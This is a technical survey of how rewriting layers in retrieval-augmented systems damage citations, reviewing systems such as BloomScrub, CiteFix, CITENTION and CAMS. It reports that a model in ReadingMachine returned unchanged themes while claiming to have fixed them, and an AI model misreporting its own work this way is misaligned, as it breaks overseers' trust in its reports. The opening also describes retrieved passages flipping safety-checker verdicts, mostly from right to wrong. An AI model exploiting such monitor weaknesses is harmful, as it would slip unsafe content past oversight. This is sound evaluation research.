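If a system rewrites only the answers that its safety checker flags, rewriting can damage citations only in those answers. Including the retrieved documents in the checker's input can change which answers it flags, even when those documents are harmless.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 6,795 harmful requests and had eight models respond to them. Five safety checkers then judged each response twice, first seeing only the request and response, then also seeing up to five Wikipedia passages retrieved for the request. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average. When the checkers judged requests without responses, adding passages changed 10.9% of verdicts.

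One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. GPT-oss-20B, the checker whose verdicts on responses changed most, reversed 12.4% of them with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The researchers examined 150 of the changed verdicts on responses by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

They suggest that ordinary encyclopedia text makes the checkers more likely to call something safe. This fits their results for requests, where adding passages made the checkers miss more of the harmful requests but raise fewer false alarms about 1,569 harmless ones. Telling the checkers to ignore the passages reduced the changes in verdicts on responses for all five, but didn't eliminate them.

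In the safety loop, the rewriter needs the documents to keep its claims accurate, but the safety checker is more consistent without them. A developer could give the documents to the rewriter but not to the safety checker, then use a separate check to compare the new answer with its sources.

The instability also matters when testing a layer. If an evaluator shows the checker different documents in two runs, some answers will be rewritten in only one run, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the rewriter. She and colleagues measured only verdicts, not rewriting or citations. Most of their requests were openly harmful, so the rate for everyday cited answers could be quite different.

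### Automatic correction with a required citation

*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a system that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. The system combines automatic correction with a rule about citations. One component retrieves passages from policy documents, and another writes an answer with citation markers. A third checks the answer for violations, such as recommending a particular course, then corrects minor violations automatically and rejects answers with major ones.

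The last component assembles the citations, taking document titles and section names from the university's database. Every substantive answer must have at least one citation. If the system can't find support for an answer, it declines to answer or refers the student to a human adviser.

The system sensibly adds titles and sections after the correction, so the correction can't garble them. But the citation markers are already in the draft when the third component edits it, and Torkian and Zhou didn't test whether the markers are still beside the right claims afterwards.

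Requiring at least one citation is also a weak safeguard. An answer with five claims, each with its own citation, would still satisfy the rule if a correction deleted four of the citations. A stricter rule would require every claim cited before the correction to still have a citation afterwards.

The evidence for the rule is weak. Two reviewers found unsupported claims in two of 20 answers written without it and in none of 20 written with it. If the rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. Requiring three citations also left no unsupported claims in 20 answers, but it raised the share of questions the system refused from 6.7% to 10.0%.

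Torkian and Zhou also tested the safety checks with 30 difficult queries. The system correctly refused 12 of the 14 scored unsafe queries and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones. One of the two failures on unsafe queries concerned the university's Aiken campus. The system retrieved rules from the Columbia campus and didn't detect the mismatch. An answer based on those rules could mislead the student even if its citation were real and supported every word.

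### How BloomScrub finds and removes copied text

Anti-copying layers use a similar loop, but they can test for copying much more precisely than a model can judge safety. BloomScrub tests for it with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a large collection.

The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a piece of text, a program uses several formulas to calculate positions in the row from the text, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a piece later, the program calculates its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the piece was never added. If they are all 1, it probably was, but other pieces may have set the same bits, so the filter can report a false match. The filter lets the system check an answer against thousands of articles without storing their text.

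BloomScrub first adds every 25-character piece of the protected texts to the filter, then looks up every overlapping 25-character piece of the answer. The sentence about Maria Lopez has 77 characters, so it contains 53 such pieces. If all 53 match, they form one copied passage of 25 + 53 − 1 = 77 characters.

If the longest copied passage reaches the limit, a language model paraphrases the whole answer and is told to rewrite that passage completely. The system then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most five rewrites, after which the system can refuse to answer.

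With refusal switched on, the system can guarantee that no answer contains a copied passage longer than the limit. It can't guarantee that a rewritten answer keeps its original meaning. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the meaning, but it doesn't include the source or mention citations, hedges or quotation marks.

### What the rewriting did to news articles

To test BloomScrub, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 news articles from the NewsQA collection, which made it likely to reproduce them. They then gave it the opening of each article and had it continue the text. A standard copy of the same model did the rewriting. The table compares the results with and without BloomScrub. Ratings are out of 5, and higher is better.

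| Measure | Without BloomScrub | With BloomScrub |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match with the article's real continuation | 314 characters | 50 characters |
| Score on factual questions (F1) | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Relevance | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Faithfulness | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Absence of invented details | 2.9 | 2.5 |

BloomScrub clearly removed long copied passages. Its unchanged score on factual questions may be weak evidence that rewriting preserves accuracy, though. Answers to such questions are often only a few words long, too short to reach the copying limit, so they would not have triggered a rewrite.

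The faithfulness rating is more relevant, but it doesn't measure whether a cited source supports a claim. A model judge compared each text with the passage that came next in the article. The small model wrote from memory, so its text often differed from that passage even before rewriting, which is why the rating started at only 2.8. A true statement from elsewhere in the article could also lower the rating. The drop to 2.5 suggests that rewriting moved the content further from the article, but it can't show how many claims lost their support. On a second collection, of *New York Times* articles, the rating fell only from 2.2 to 2.1.

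The researchers also tried rewriting without pointing out the copied passages. On NewsQA, 12.1% of the rewritten texts still contained a match of more than 50 characters, compared with 5.6% when they pointed the passages out, but the faithfulness rating was the same. The loss of faithfulness therefore seems to come from paraphrasing in general, not from the instruction to reword a particular passage.

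In one of their examples, the original text about an Iraqi official named Al-Majeed included the sentence "His execution had been delayed for political rather than legal reasons." After two rewrites, the reason given for the delay was "the complexity of the trials and the need for thorough investigations". The rewriter had invented this reason, which is close to the opposite of the original one. The second rewrite also left out Al-Majeed's name and called him a "chemical engineer", apparently because the draft began in the middle of a sentence about his "chemical nickname".

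Some of this damage came from the experiment's design, which cut the text off at a fixed length. The first rewrite ended with "reportedly due to", so the model had to make up the rest of the sentence in the second. A finished answer wouldn't leave that gap to fill, and a stronger model would probably handle cut-off text better.

The second rewrite also dropped a sentence saying that Al-Majeed had received death sentences in four separate trials, although the instruction was to completely rewrite part of it. Deleting a copied passage satisfies the copying test as well as rewording it does, so any system with this test could lose claims in the same way.

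Many of the passages that BloomScrub failed to remove contained long names that can't easily be reworded, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters, and "Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, the U.S. military's chief spokesman in Iraq". In a cited answer, a phrase like the second identifies the speaker, so it's better for the rewriter to keep it. But if the limit is 50 characters and refusal is switched on, the system will refuse to answer because of the name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the limit could vary with the context, and exempting names and job titles would be one way to do that.

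### When a quotation is no longer a quotation

An exact quotation is the easiest part of a cited answer to check, because the reader can search the source for the words and a program can use them to find the supporting passage. An anti-copying layer removes this advantage. BloomScrub also ignores punctuation differences when it looks for matches, so it treats a marked and credited quotation the same as unmarked copying.

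The result is worse if the rewriter changes the words but keeps the quotation marks:

> Before: According to the report, "Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths." (Source A)
>
> After: According to the report, "Maria Lopez wrote that the medicine might have played a part in two of the 41 deaths." (Source A)

The second version has nearly the same meaning, and an entailment check would probably accept it. But the quotation is false because those words aren't in Source A. A simple program can catch this by searching the source for any quoted text after each rewrite. If the words aren't there, the program can remove the quotation marks and leave a paraphrase, or restore the original wording. The second option puts the copied text back, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to allow short, credited quotations. If a publisher has licensed its articles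 for quotation, the developer can exempt those articles from the filter.

Safety rewriting can also falsify quotations. CR4T has a rule to neutralize hostile or demeaning language. If an answer accurately quotes a politician's insult, a rewriter following this rule could make the politician sound more polite than the source does.

Altered quotations sometimes reach readers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

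Perplexity's answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham contains an error similar to the one in the invented example. The BBC had quoted the leader of the Unite union as saying that its members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", which could reach £8,000. Perplexity changed this to "Our members cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" but kept the quotation marks. The amount is right and the point is similar, but the union leader didn't use those words, and they are less forceful than the original.

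Other errors changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet", which is a judgement about Türkiye instead of a statement about the EU's position. ChatGPT quoted a Ukrainian minister correctly but attributed the words to President Zelensky. Perplexity also copied a source's words without quotation marks, which the American broadcaster NPR said could count as plagiarism.

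An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, had similar results. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the cited article. That figure is a share of quotations, while the later 12% is a share of answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether assistants improved.

The union leader's quotation looks as though a paraphrasing layer changed it, but neither study can show which stage did. The main model could have reworded the quotation while writing the answer, and some errors may come from the sources. For example, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war", when he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." The Canadian journalist who checked the answer suspected that ChatGPT had picked up the phrase from news reports that paraphrased him. Tracing such an error requires the text from before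 and after each layer, and the journalists saw only the finished answers.

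## Repairing citations or text after a change

When a citation no longer supports its claim, a developer can replace the citation or revise the text to match the source. Suppose a layer has changed the sentence about Maria Lopez to "The drug contributed to two of the 41 deaths" but kept the link to Source A. The developer could look for a document that supports this stronger claim, or restore Lopez's name and the words "may have". Either repair can make the citation accurate, but only restoring the text lets the reader learn what Source A says.

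### Which one is broken

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes response failure from citation failure, which helps in deciding whether to repair the text or the citations. In the paper's example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One retrieved document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", that is a response failure, because no document supports the answer and so no citation can fix it. If the model gives the right date but cites an unrelated document instead of the one about the capital, that is a citation failure, because the answer is good but the evidence is incomplete.

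When a redaction or rewriting layer has changed an answer, comparing it with a saved copy of the original is enough in most cases to tell whether the text or the citation needs repair. The text needs repair if a change in wording left the claim unsupported, and the citation needs repair if the wording is the same but the link has moved or disappeared.

Without the saved copy, the developer has to guess whether to repair the text or the citation, and a wrong guess can do harm. For example, a layer might move the link for the correct sentence "The hospital stopped using the drug in June" to Source A, which contains nothing about June. A text repair that reads only Source A might then delete the sentence.

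### Finding the right source again

In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) describe a method they developed at Amazon for repairing citations in a system that answers questions from documents. With one of their models, about 80% of the facts that readers couldn't verify from the cited document were in another document the system had retrieved, so the model had the information but cited the wrong document.

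CiteFix works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer at its citations, so that each piece of text ends with one or more links.
2. It counts the links after each piece.
3. It scores every retrieved document for similarity to the piece.
4. It replaces the links with the same number of top-scoring documents.

The simplest score counts the words that the piece and the document share. A second score adds the document's relevance to the user's question, weighting the word count at 0.8 and the relevance at 0.2. A third, BERTScore, represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context, finds the most similar word in the document for each word in the piece, and averages those similarities. The researchers also trained a version of BERTScore on examples of supporting and non-supporting documents, and tried asking a language model for the number of the best source.

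The table shows how much correction improved the results of Model C, the cheapest proprietary model tested. Nine out of ten pieces took no longer than the time shown.

| Matching method | Overall accuracy | Facts correctly cited | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and relevance | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| BERTScore | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 s |
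| BERTScore, trained for the task | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
| Language model | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

Counting words did almost as well as the trained model and took a small fraction of the time. Human auditors judged the answers, which is a strength, but there were only 50 questions, so a relative gain of 15.8% amounts to fewer than eight of them. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

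Repair can also make good citations worse. Model B, a newer model, cited well from the start, with overall accuracy 21% above Model C's. That lead fell to 10.5% after correction using shared words and relevance, but stayed at 21% after correction using the trained BERTScore. Developers should therefore test a repair method on the model that writes the answers, and leave alone any citation that already passes a support check.

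CiteFix has two other weaknesses when a layer has changed the answer. Because it keeps the number of links fixed, it always picks some document, even if the layer has added a claim that no document supports. It also uses the links to divide the answer into pieces. If a layer deletes the link after the sentence about Maria Lopez, CiteFix treats that sentence and the next as one piece and chooses one source for both.

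Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a paid service that compares each sentence of an answer with up to 200 passages and cites only those that reach a confidence threshold, so it can leave a claim without a citation. The whole sentence must be correct to get one. "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation when the film is *Titanic*, although Winslet did star in it. If the developer tells the service who wrote each passage, it also takes into account whom the answer credits with a claim. For example, when a Wikipedia passage says that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital" has good support, but the same claim credited to the government of Ontario has less.

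A sample result in the service's own documentation contains a citation error. It links the sentence "It was released in 1997" to a passage that describes the ship and gives no release date. It should have linked to the other passage, which gives the exact day.

Some repairs are meant only to raise automatic scores. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that tidies the citations in automatically written fact-checking articles. It fixes mismatched brackets and replaces file names with web addresses, so broken links work again. But if an article mentions a source without citing it, the program also adds that source to the set of citations without connecting it to any claim, which is useless to a reader. The paper acknowledges that the purpose is to raise the scores and that the program doesn't check whether sources support the claims.

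### Adding all the citations afterwards

If a layer has removed or scrambled most of the links, the developer might discard the rest and cite the finished text from scratch. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations to a draft, nearly all using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how the most advanced method of each kind performed on four collections.

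Coverage here means the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. Correctness combines precision and recall against the same list.

| Collection | While writing: coverage / correctness | Afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
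| FEVER (checking single facts) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which citing after writing finds more of the sources and citing while writing produces fewer mistakes. In these figures, the trade-off is clear only on FEVER, while on ALCE citing after writing was better on both measures. The advanced methods also differ in how they search for and check evidence, so the timing of citation may not explain the gaps.

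Two library experts then rated a sample of answers from all the methods. Every claim had proper support in 78% of the answers with citations added after writing and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Fabricated citations, or citations to documents outside the reference collection, appeared in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second.

For ALCE and LongBench-Cite, the researchers first produced a draft without citations, which resembles an answer whose links a layer has stripped. The results suggest that citing such an answer again is a reasonable fallback, though far from reliable with a model this small. They don't cover drafts that a layer has also distorted. A method that attaches sources to a finished text takes the text as given, so it isn't designed to detect a missing "may".

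### Right answers with missing sources

Redoing citations is hardest when a claim needs several sources. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored the citations only when the answer was correct. For questions that one document could answer, models with at least 3 billion parameters cited the right document more than 95% of the time. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, GPT-5.2 found 87.0% of the evidence and Llama 3.1 8B found 54.3%. Most models cited too few documents, usually citing the one that contained the answer and leaving out those needed to reach it.

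A paraphrasing layer can create these difficult claims by merging sentences that cite different sources. For example, "The hospital stopped using the drug, which may have contributed to two deaths, in June" needs both Source A and Source B, although each original sentence needed only one.

To recover missing sources, Buchmann and Gurevych built CITENTION, which combines three kinds of evidence about each document:

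- how probable the model considered a citation to the document when it wrote the answer
- how much attention the model paid to the document, measured by the internal weights that control how strongly each word depends on earlier text
- how well the document matches the question and answer according to a search program

CITENTION adds the scores, using weights learned from examples, and cites the documents with the highest totals. In the Kinshasa example, attention would be most useful for finding the report of the coup, because the report contains the date the model wrote. The search program also uses the question, so it is more likely to find the document about the capital.

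The researchers tested this on six open models. The combination found better evidence than the models' own citations in all but one pairing of model and dataset, with an average relative gain of at least 5% for each model. It worked less well when the attention calculation included the model's written reasoning, so they excluded those words.

Using CITENTION after a layer has rewritten the text raises three problems. CITENTION needs the main model's internal values, which hosted-model providers rarely share. Those values come from processing the original wording, so the developer would have to calculate the scores before the layer runs. Finally, CITENTION, like CiteFix, always selects a set number of documents, so it also needs a separate check that they support the text.

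### Restoring citations in a long synthesis

Morrissey's problem was easier in one respect because ReadingMachine recorded which document had supplied each point. Its citations disappeared while a model was adding omitted points to a summary. The model added the points in batches and rewrote the entire summary for each batch, so any rewrite could drop an earlier citation.

The first repair was to give the model the required citations and the points they belonged to, and have it rewrite the text to include them all. This restored only about a third of the missing citations. Morrissey again blames the model's tendency to favor readable paragraphs, which persisted despite explicit instructions to include more citations than usual. The model also had to keep track of the list and write good prose at the same time.

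In the second repair, the model wrote a list of small changes instead of a new text. Each change included an exact copy of an existing sentence and either added a citation to it or added a new sentence after it. An ordinary program then made the changes, so the rest of the text stayed as it was.

This worked much better, although the model sometimes copied a sentence inexactly and the program couldn't find it. Morrissey suggests also accepting close matches. The final text had 137 citations, and 152 documents in the collection had supplied points. Some claims had as many as 14 citations, which is a lot for a reader to check. Morrissey ran the full system on only one large collection and didn't measure whether each restored citation supported its sentence.

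ReadingMachine also showed why a program should confirm that a repair has happened. When Morrissey asked a model to reorganize some overloaded themes and explain its changes, the model sometimes returned the same themes and reported that it had fixed them. A model could also report fixing citations that it had left unchanged, and comparing the links before and after would catch this.

### Changing the text to fit the source

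RARR, the 2022 system by Gao, Dai and colleagues whose preservation score appeared earlier, is an influential early example of text repair. It writes questions about a text and searches the web for passages that answer them. For each question, it checks whether the passage and the text give the same answer. If they disagree, a language model edits the text to match the passage. RARR returns the edited text with the evidence it found.

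If a draft says that the hospital stopped using the drug in July, RARR might generate the question "When did the hospital stop using the drug?" If a passage says June, the two answers would disagree, and the edit would change that one word. A missing "may" is harder to catch this way. If the question is "How many deaths did the drug contribute to?", the answer is "two" for both the strengthened sentence and Source A, unless the model distinguishes a fact from a possibility.

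Companies now sell similar corrections. According to a Microsoft blog post, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), the feature described earlier sends a new request to a language model when it finds an unsupported sentence. The model rewrites the sentence if the source document contains related material. If not, the system may remove it.

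The search company Vectara sells a corrector meant to make as few changes as possible. According to Vectara's *Hallucination correction*, the corrector returns the new text with an explanation of each change, which helps anyone who later needs to know what happened to a claim. The trade outlet SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an application can also show the original text and offer the correction as an option.

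However, a correction can leave unsupported text in place. In the sample in Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition*, a draft dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920 and lists France, Britain, Italy and Japan as its main negotiators. The source gives the date as 28 June 1919 and mentions only the United States as playing a major role. The corrected text fixes the year and replaces Japan with the United States, but it keeps France, Britain and Italy. All three did negotiate the treaty, but citing this source for the sentence would still be inaccurate because the source does not mention their role.

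A corrector has the same side effects as any other layer that edits the answer. For example, replacing "Japan" with "the United States" makes the text 12 characters longer, which shifts the position of every later citation.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests how much text a careful corrector can preserve. A checker flagged 3,014 of 7,926 claims in 916 answers as needing repair, and the researchers compared three ways of handling them.

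| Repair | Claims kept |
|---|---|
| Delete every flagged claim | 62.0% |
| Replace the claim with text from the source where possible, otherwise delete it | 71.6% |
| Rewrite the claim, or use text from the source if that fails, otherwise delete it | 79.3% |

The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, but only 913 (54%) passed a final check. A system without that check would have delivered the other 773 as well. The pass rate may differ from the share of claims that were correct, because the checker may have flagged good claims or passed bad ones. Readers can find copied text word for word in the source, but an anti-copying layer that runs later may rewrite it again.

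A Microsoft patent application, *REWRITING TEXT GENERATED BY A GENERATIVE MODEL* (Potash, 2026; EP 4736060, published in May), comes closest to a text-repair method designed around citations. It describes a system that detects citations while the main model is still writing. When a citation appears, a classifier compares the text it belongs to, such as the sentence before it, with the cited web page. If the page doesn't support the text, a second model receives both and rewrites the text. The second model may also receive the user's question and some of the main model's internal values.

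The application covers several ways to present the result, such as showing the first version and then replacing it, or highlighting the unsupported text and letting the user ask for a rewrite. If the system rewrites the text again, the rewriter receives the web page again, whereas the safety rewriter in PolicyMem never receives the sources. A patent application doesn't show that Microsoft uses the method or that it works well.

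The design also assumes that the main model cited the right page. The CiteFix audit suggests that errors often arise at this step, at least for Model C. When a correct claim has the wrong link, rewriting it to match the linked page fixes the citation but loses correct information. Checking the claim against the other retrieved documents before editing would avoid this, provided the check uses the claim from before any layer changed it.

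### A new source for a distorted claim

The invented example shows why the check should use the earlier wording. The layer has produced "The drug contributed to two of the 41 deaths." Suppose the system had also retrieved Source D, a campaign group's leaflet containing that exact sentence. The main model had the leaflet as input but based its answer on Lopez's more cautious statement.

| Repair | Result |
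|---|---|
| Counting shared words | Sources A and D tie, because both contain every word of the new sentence |
| Searching for a source that entails the sentence | The link moves from Source A to Source D |
| Editing the sentence to match Source A | "Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths." |

The second repair makes the citation accurate but hides the layer's mistake, since the failed link to Source A was the only sign that the claim had changed. The reader now gets a campaign group's assertion instead of a cautious statement by a named person, although nobody chose that substitution. An evaluator would find the error by comparing the claim with the saved passage from Source A, but would miss it if they accepted support from any source.

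To prevent this, the system checks whether the old claim entails the new one before it searches for a new source. Here it doesn't, so the system sends the sentence to text repair instead.

### Support without origin

The main objection to citation repair is that the new source may support a claim that came from somewhere else. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds evidence that agrees with a statement, from contributive attribution, which estimates how much each part of the prompt affected what the model wrote. CiteFix and Google's service provide only corroborative attribution. The experiments with planted phrases showed that the model's own citations don't guarantee contributive attribution either.

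The difference matters a lot when someone investigates how an answer arose. Suppose a hospital's assistant tells staff that the drug contributed to two deaths, with a link to Source D, and the hospital wants to keep the error from recurring. An investigator who trusts the link would remove the leaflet from the collection, but the paraphraser that caused the error by dropping "may" would keep doing so in later answers.

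An investigator needs a record of the steps between the sources and the answer. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* traces claims in answers that a system produces through several intermediate texts. It starts with a claim in the final answer, looks for evidence in the texts used to write it, and works backwards to the original documents. In one example, it traced a claim about insulin prices to a passage in which a speaker named Stein mentions proposed legislation in North Carolina. For the hospital's assistant, the same approach could compare the paraphrase with the main model's answer and find the step at which "may" disappeared, but only if the system had saved both.

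Where the model got a claim matters less to a reader who wants to know whether the hospital really stopped using the drug in June. If Source B is reliable and supports that date, it matters little whether the date came from Source B, another document or the model's training. A repaired citation may even be better than the original if it leads to a clearer or more authoritative source.

A search for support looks for documents that agree with the claim, so it can find Source B and miss another document saying that the hospital used the drug until August. The citation would be accurate, but the reader wouldn't learn that the sources disagree. A repair step can reduce this risk by also searching the retrieved documents for contradictions and showing the reader any it finds.

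## Carrying source identifiers through generation and rewriting

Citation repair has to match claims to sources after the text is finished. Another design gives each claim an identifier before the model writes anything. The identifier points to an exact span of a source document, and the model must attach it to any sentence it writes from that claim. If a later step changes the sentence but keeps the identifier, a program can still find the source span.

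Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system of this kind called CAMS, which summarizes several news articles about the same event.

### How CAMS writes a summary

1. A language model splits each article into claims. For each claim it returns a version in its own words, an exact quotation that supports it, and the document's identifier.
2. An ordinary program searches the document for the quotation and stores its start and end positions.
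3. The system groups claims that mean the same thing, often from different articles. Each group has an identifier, such as g3, that leads to the quotations of all its members.
4. A selection program chooses groups for the summary. It favors groups that appear in several articles, have good support from their own quotations and add something new.
5. A language model receives the chosen claims, but not the articles, and writes the summary. It has to end every sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used.
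6. An entailment model checks each sentence against the quotations behind its identifiers. If a sentence fails, the system tries to repair it up to twice and then deletes it.

The model in the first step never reports positions, because language models often miscount them. The program first looks for an exact match, which located 88% of quotations in Guan's test. If that fails, it ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation and accepts a close match, which located another 9%. It drops the remaining 3% along with their claims. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, replaced Claude Opus 4.8, the program located about 90% of quotations instead of 97%, because Llama copied text less reliably.

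CAMS stores the quotation separately from the reworded claim because the quotation has to match the source exactly, while the claim has to make sense by itself. To make the claim clear, the model replaces words like "it" with the name they refer to. Suppose a newspaper article, Source E, mentions the hospital and continues, "It stopped using the drug in June." The claim becomes "The hospital stopped using the drug in June." Searching Source E for the claim would find no exact match, but searching for the quotation would. If the model fills in the wrong hospital, the quotation is still intact, and someone can compare the two to find the mistake.

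Grouping claims by similarity score alone can merge ones that contradict each other, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed". CAMS merges claims only if each entails the other. With this check, 90% of the pairs it grouped belonged together, compared with 71% without it. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a similar rule in a system that draws recommendations from research papers. When the system merges duplicate claims, it keeps the records of all the papers they came from. It also leaves out any recommendation it can't trace to a claim and a paper.

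The final check first tests whether the quotations entail the whole sentence. It then splits the sentence into single facts and tests each one, to catch additions that the first test may miss. For example, if the model writes "The hospital stopped using the drug in June after complaints from families," but the quotations don't mention complaints, the second test should catch that addition.

### The example in an identifier table

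Suppose the system has Sources A, B, D (the campaign group's leaflet) and E (the newspaper article). The table shows what it would store, with positions measured in characters, as in the earlier examples. CAMS instead measures positions in tokens, the word pieces that models process.

| Identifier | Claim | Exact quotation | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. | The same words | Source A, 0 to 77 |
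| g2 | The hospital stopped using the drug in June. | The same words | Source B, 0 to 44 |
| g2 | The hospital stopped using the drug in June. | It stopped using the drug in June. | Source E, 120 to 154 |
| g3 | The drug contributed to two of the 41 deaths. | The same words | Source D, 0 to 45 |

The claims from Sources B and E share an identifier because they mean the same thing. The claims from Lopez and the leaflet stay apart because neither entails the other. If the system selects g1 and g2, the model might write:

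> Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (g1) The hospital stopped using it in June. (g2)

The application then replaces g1 with a link to Source A, and g2 with links to Sources B and E.

Guan didn't test CAMS with a redaction or paraphrasing layer after it, but the example shows how the identifiers could help. Masking Lopez's name shortens the answer without affecting the table, because the table stores positions in the sources. A paraphraser can swap the two sentences as long as it moves each identifier with its claim. If it merges them, a program can check that the new sentence still has both g1 and g2.

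If the paraphraser writes "The drug contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (g1)", the identifier still links to Lopez's sentence. A checker can then see that her name and the word "may" are missing, and the system can restore them.

CAMS's repair rule could make this case worse. When a sentence fails because of its citation, CAMS first looks for another group that supports the sentence and rewrites the text only if that doesn't work. Here it could replace g1 with g3 and cite the leaflet for a claim that originally came from Lopez. A layer that edits finished answers should keep the identifier fixed and repair the wording.

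Storing the table is also a problem, because it contains text that a privacy or anti-copying layer may have removed from the answer. Guan published about 320,000 claim records without the quotations, to avoid redistributing news text. A script uses the positions to restore the quotations from the user's own copy of the articles. A company could store its table the same way, but it would have to keep an unchanged copy of each source, and the reworded claims would still contain personal names.

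### What CAMS guarantees

CAMS guarantees that every sentence in the summary links to at least one specific span of a source. The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the models are, because the program keeps only quotations it has located and CAMS deletes any sentence whose identifiers it can't read.

A source identifier doesn't guarantee that the span it points to supports the sentence. If the model put g2 after the sentence about Lopez, the link would lead to a real passage about the wrong subject. Guan lists five kinds of error that can remain and estimates the frequency of most of them.

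| Error | Invented example | Rate in Guan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its quotation | "May have contributed" becomes "contributed" | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| The model fills in a wrong name, time or place | "It" becomes the name of another hospital | 12% of claims |
| The program finds the quotation in the wrong place | A sentence appears twice, about different drugs | 4% of quotations |
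| The system merges claims that differ in meaning | Lopez's claim joins the leaflet's | 3% |
| The entailment model misjudges support | It accepts a sentence that has lost its "may" | Not measured directly |

The first error is especially serious for hedged claims. If the model drops "may" when it extracts a claim, the writing model never receives the original wording and will repeat the stronger version. Only comparing the claim with the quotation can reveal the change.

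For the last error, Guan reports that a model of the same general kind found 65% of the contradictions between claims, and that 81% of the contradictions it reported were real. Detecting contradictions is a different task from judging support, though. A better indication is that human annotators judged 89% of CAMS's final claims fully supported, so roughly one in nine passed every automatic check without being fully supported.

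### Better coverage, but little gain from the order

Guan compared CAMS with two systems that used the same language model. One cites whole passages as it writes a summary. The other, an earlier system called Attribute First, selects short source passages and then writes from them.

CAMS had the clearest advantage on claims with evidence in several articles. Guan gave the systems 450 statements that people had matched to passages in at least two articles, and measured how many of those passages each system found. CAMS found 64% and Attribute First found 38%. CAMS also had higher citation precision, at 75% compared with 61%. A control that added the second-best document to every citation found 57% of the passages, but its precision was 55%. When Guan turned off the grouping step, CAMS found 31%, so the gain came from grouping equivalent claims.

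Grouping also helps the system detect when sources disagree. In one set of articles about a drug recall, the company blamed an outside supplier for the contamination, while federal investigators traced it to the company's own plant. CAMS links such claims as contradictory and can report both sides. On 245 news stories, CAMS reported 61% of the disagreements that annotators had marked, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the system that cites whole passages.

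Three graduate students then checked 255 claims from each system. They saw only the claim and the text cited for it.

| System | Claims fully supported | Average time to check a claim | Cited text per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that cites whole passages | 68% | 31 seconds | 95 tokens |
| Attribute First | 82% | 14 seconds | 34 tokens |
| CAMS | 89% | 9 seconds | 22 tokens |

Checking was 3.4 times faster with CAMS than with whole passages. Most of that saving came from citing short spans, which Attribute First also does. The students couldn't open the full articles, so the measurements don't include any searching for context that an ordinary reader might do.

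CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as the system that cites whole passages, and takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10. Guan calculates that a reader recovers the extra time after checking three claims. The extra cost makes sense for legal or medical review but not for summaries that nobody checks.

Guan also tested whether the identifiers need to come before the writing. A second version of CAMS used the same claims, groups and writing model, but attached citations after the text was finished. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the normal version. Guan considers these close and concludes that the accuracy doesn't come from the order. But the second version left 11% of sentences without a citation, and it linked each claim to 1.3 spans on average instead of 1.8.

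A developer who adds identifiers to an existing system should therefore expect fewer missing citations, but not necessarily more accurate ones. CAMS has been tested only on English news summaries, so its results may not apply to question answering.

### Recording each edit as a program step

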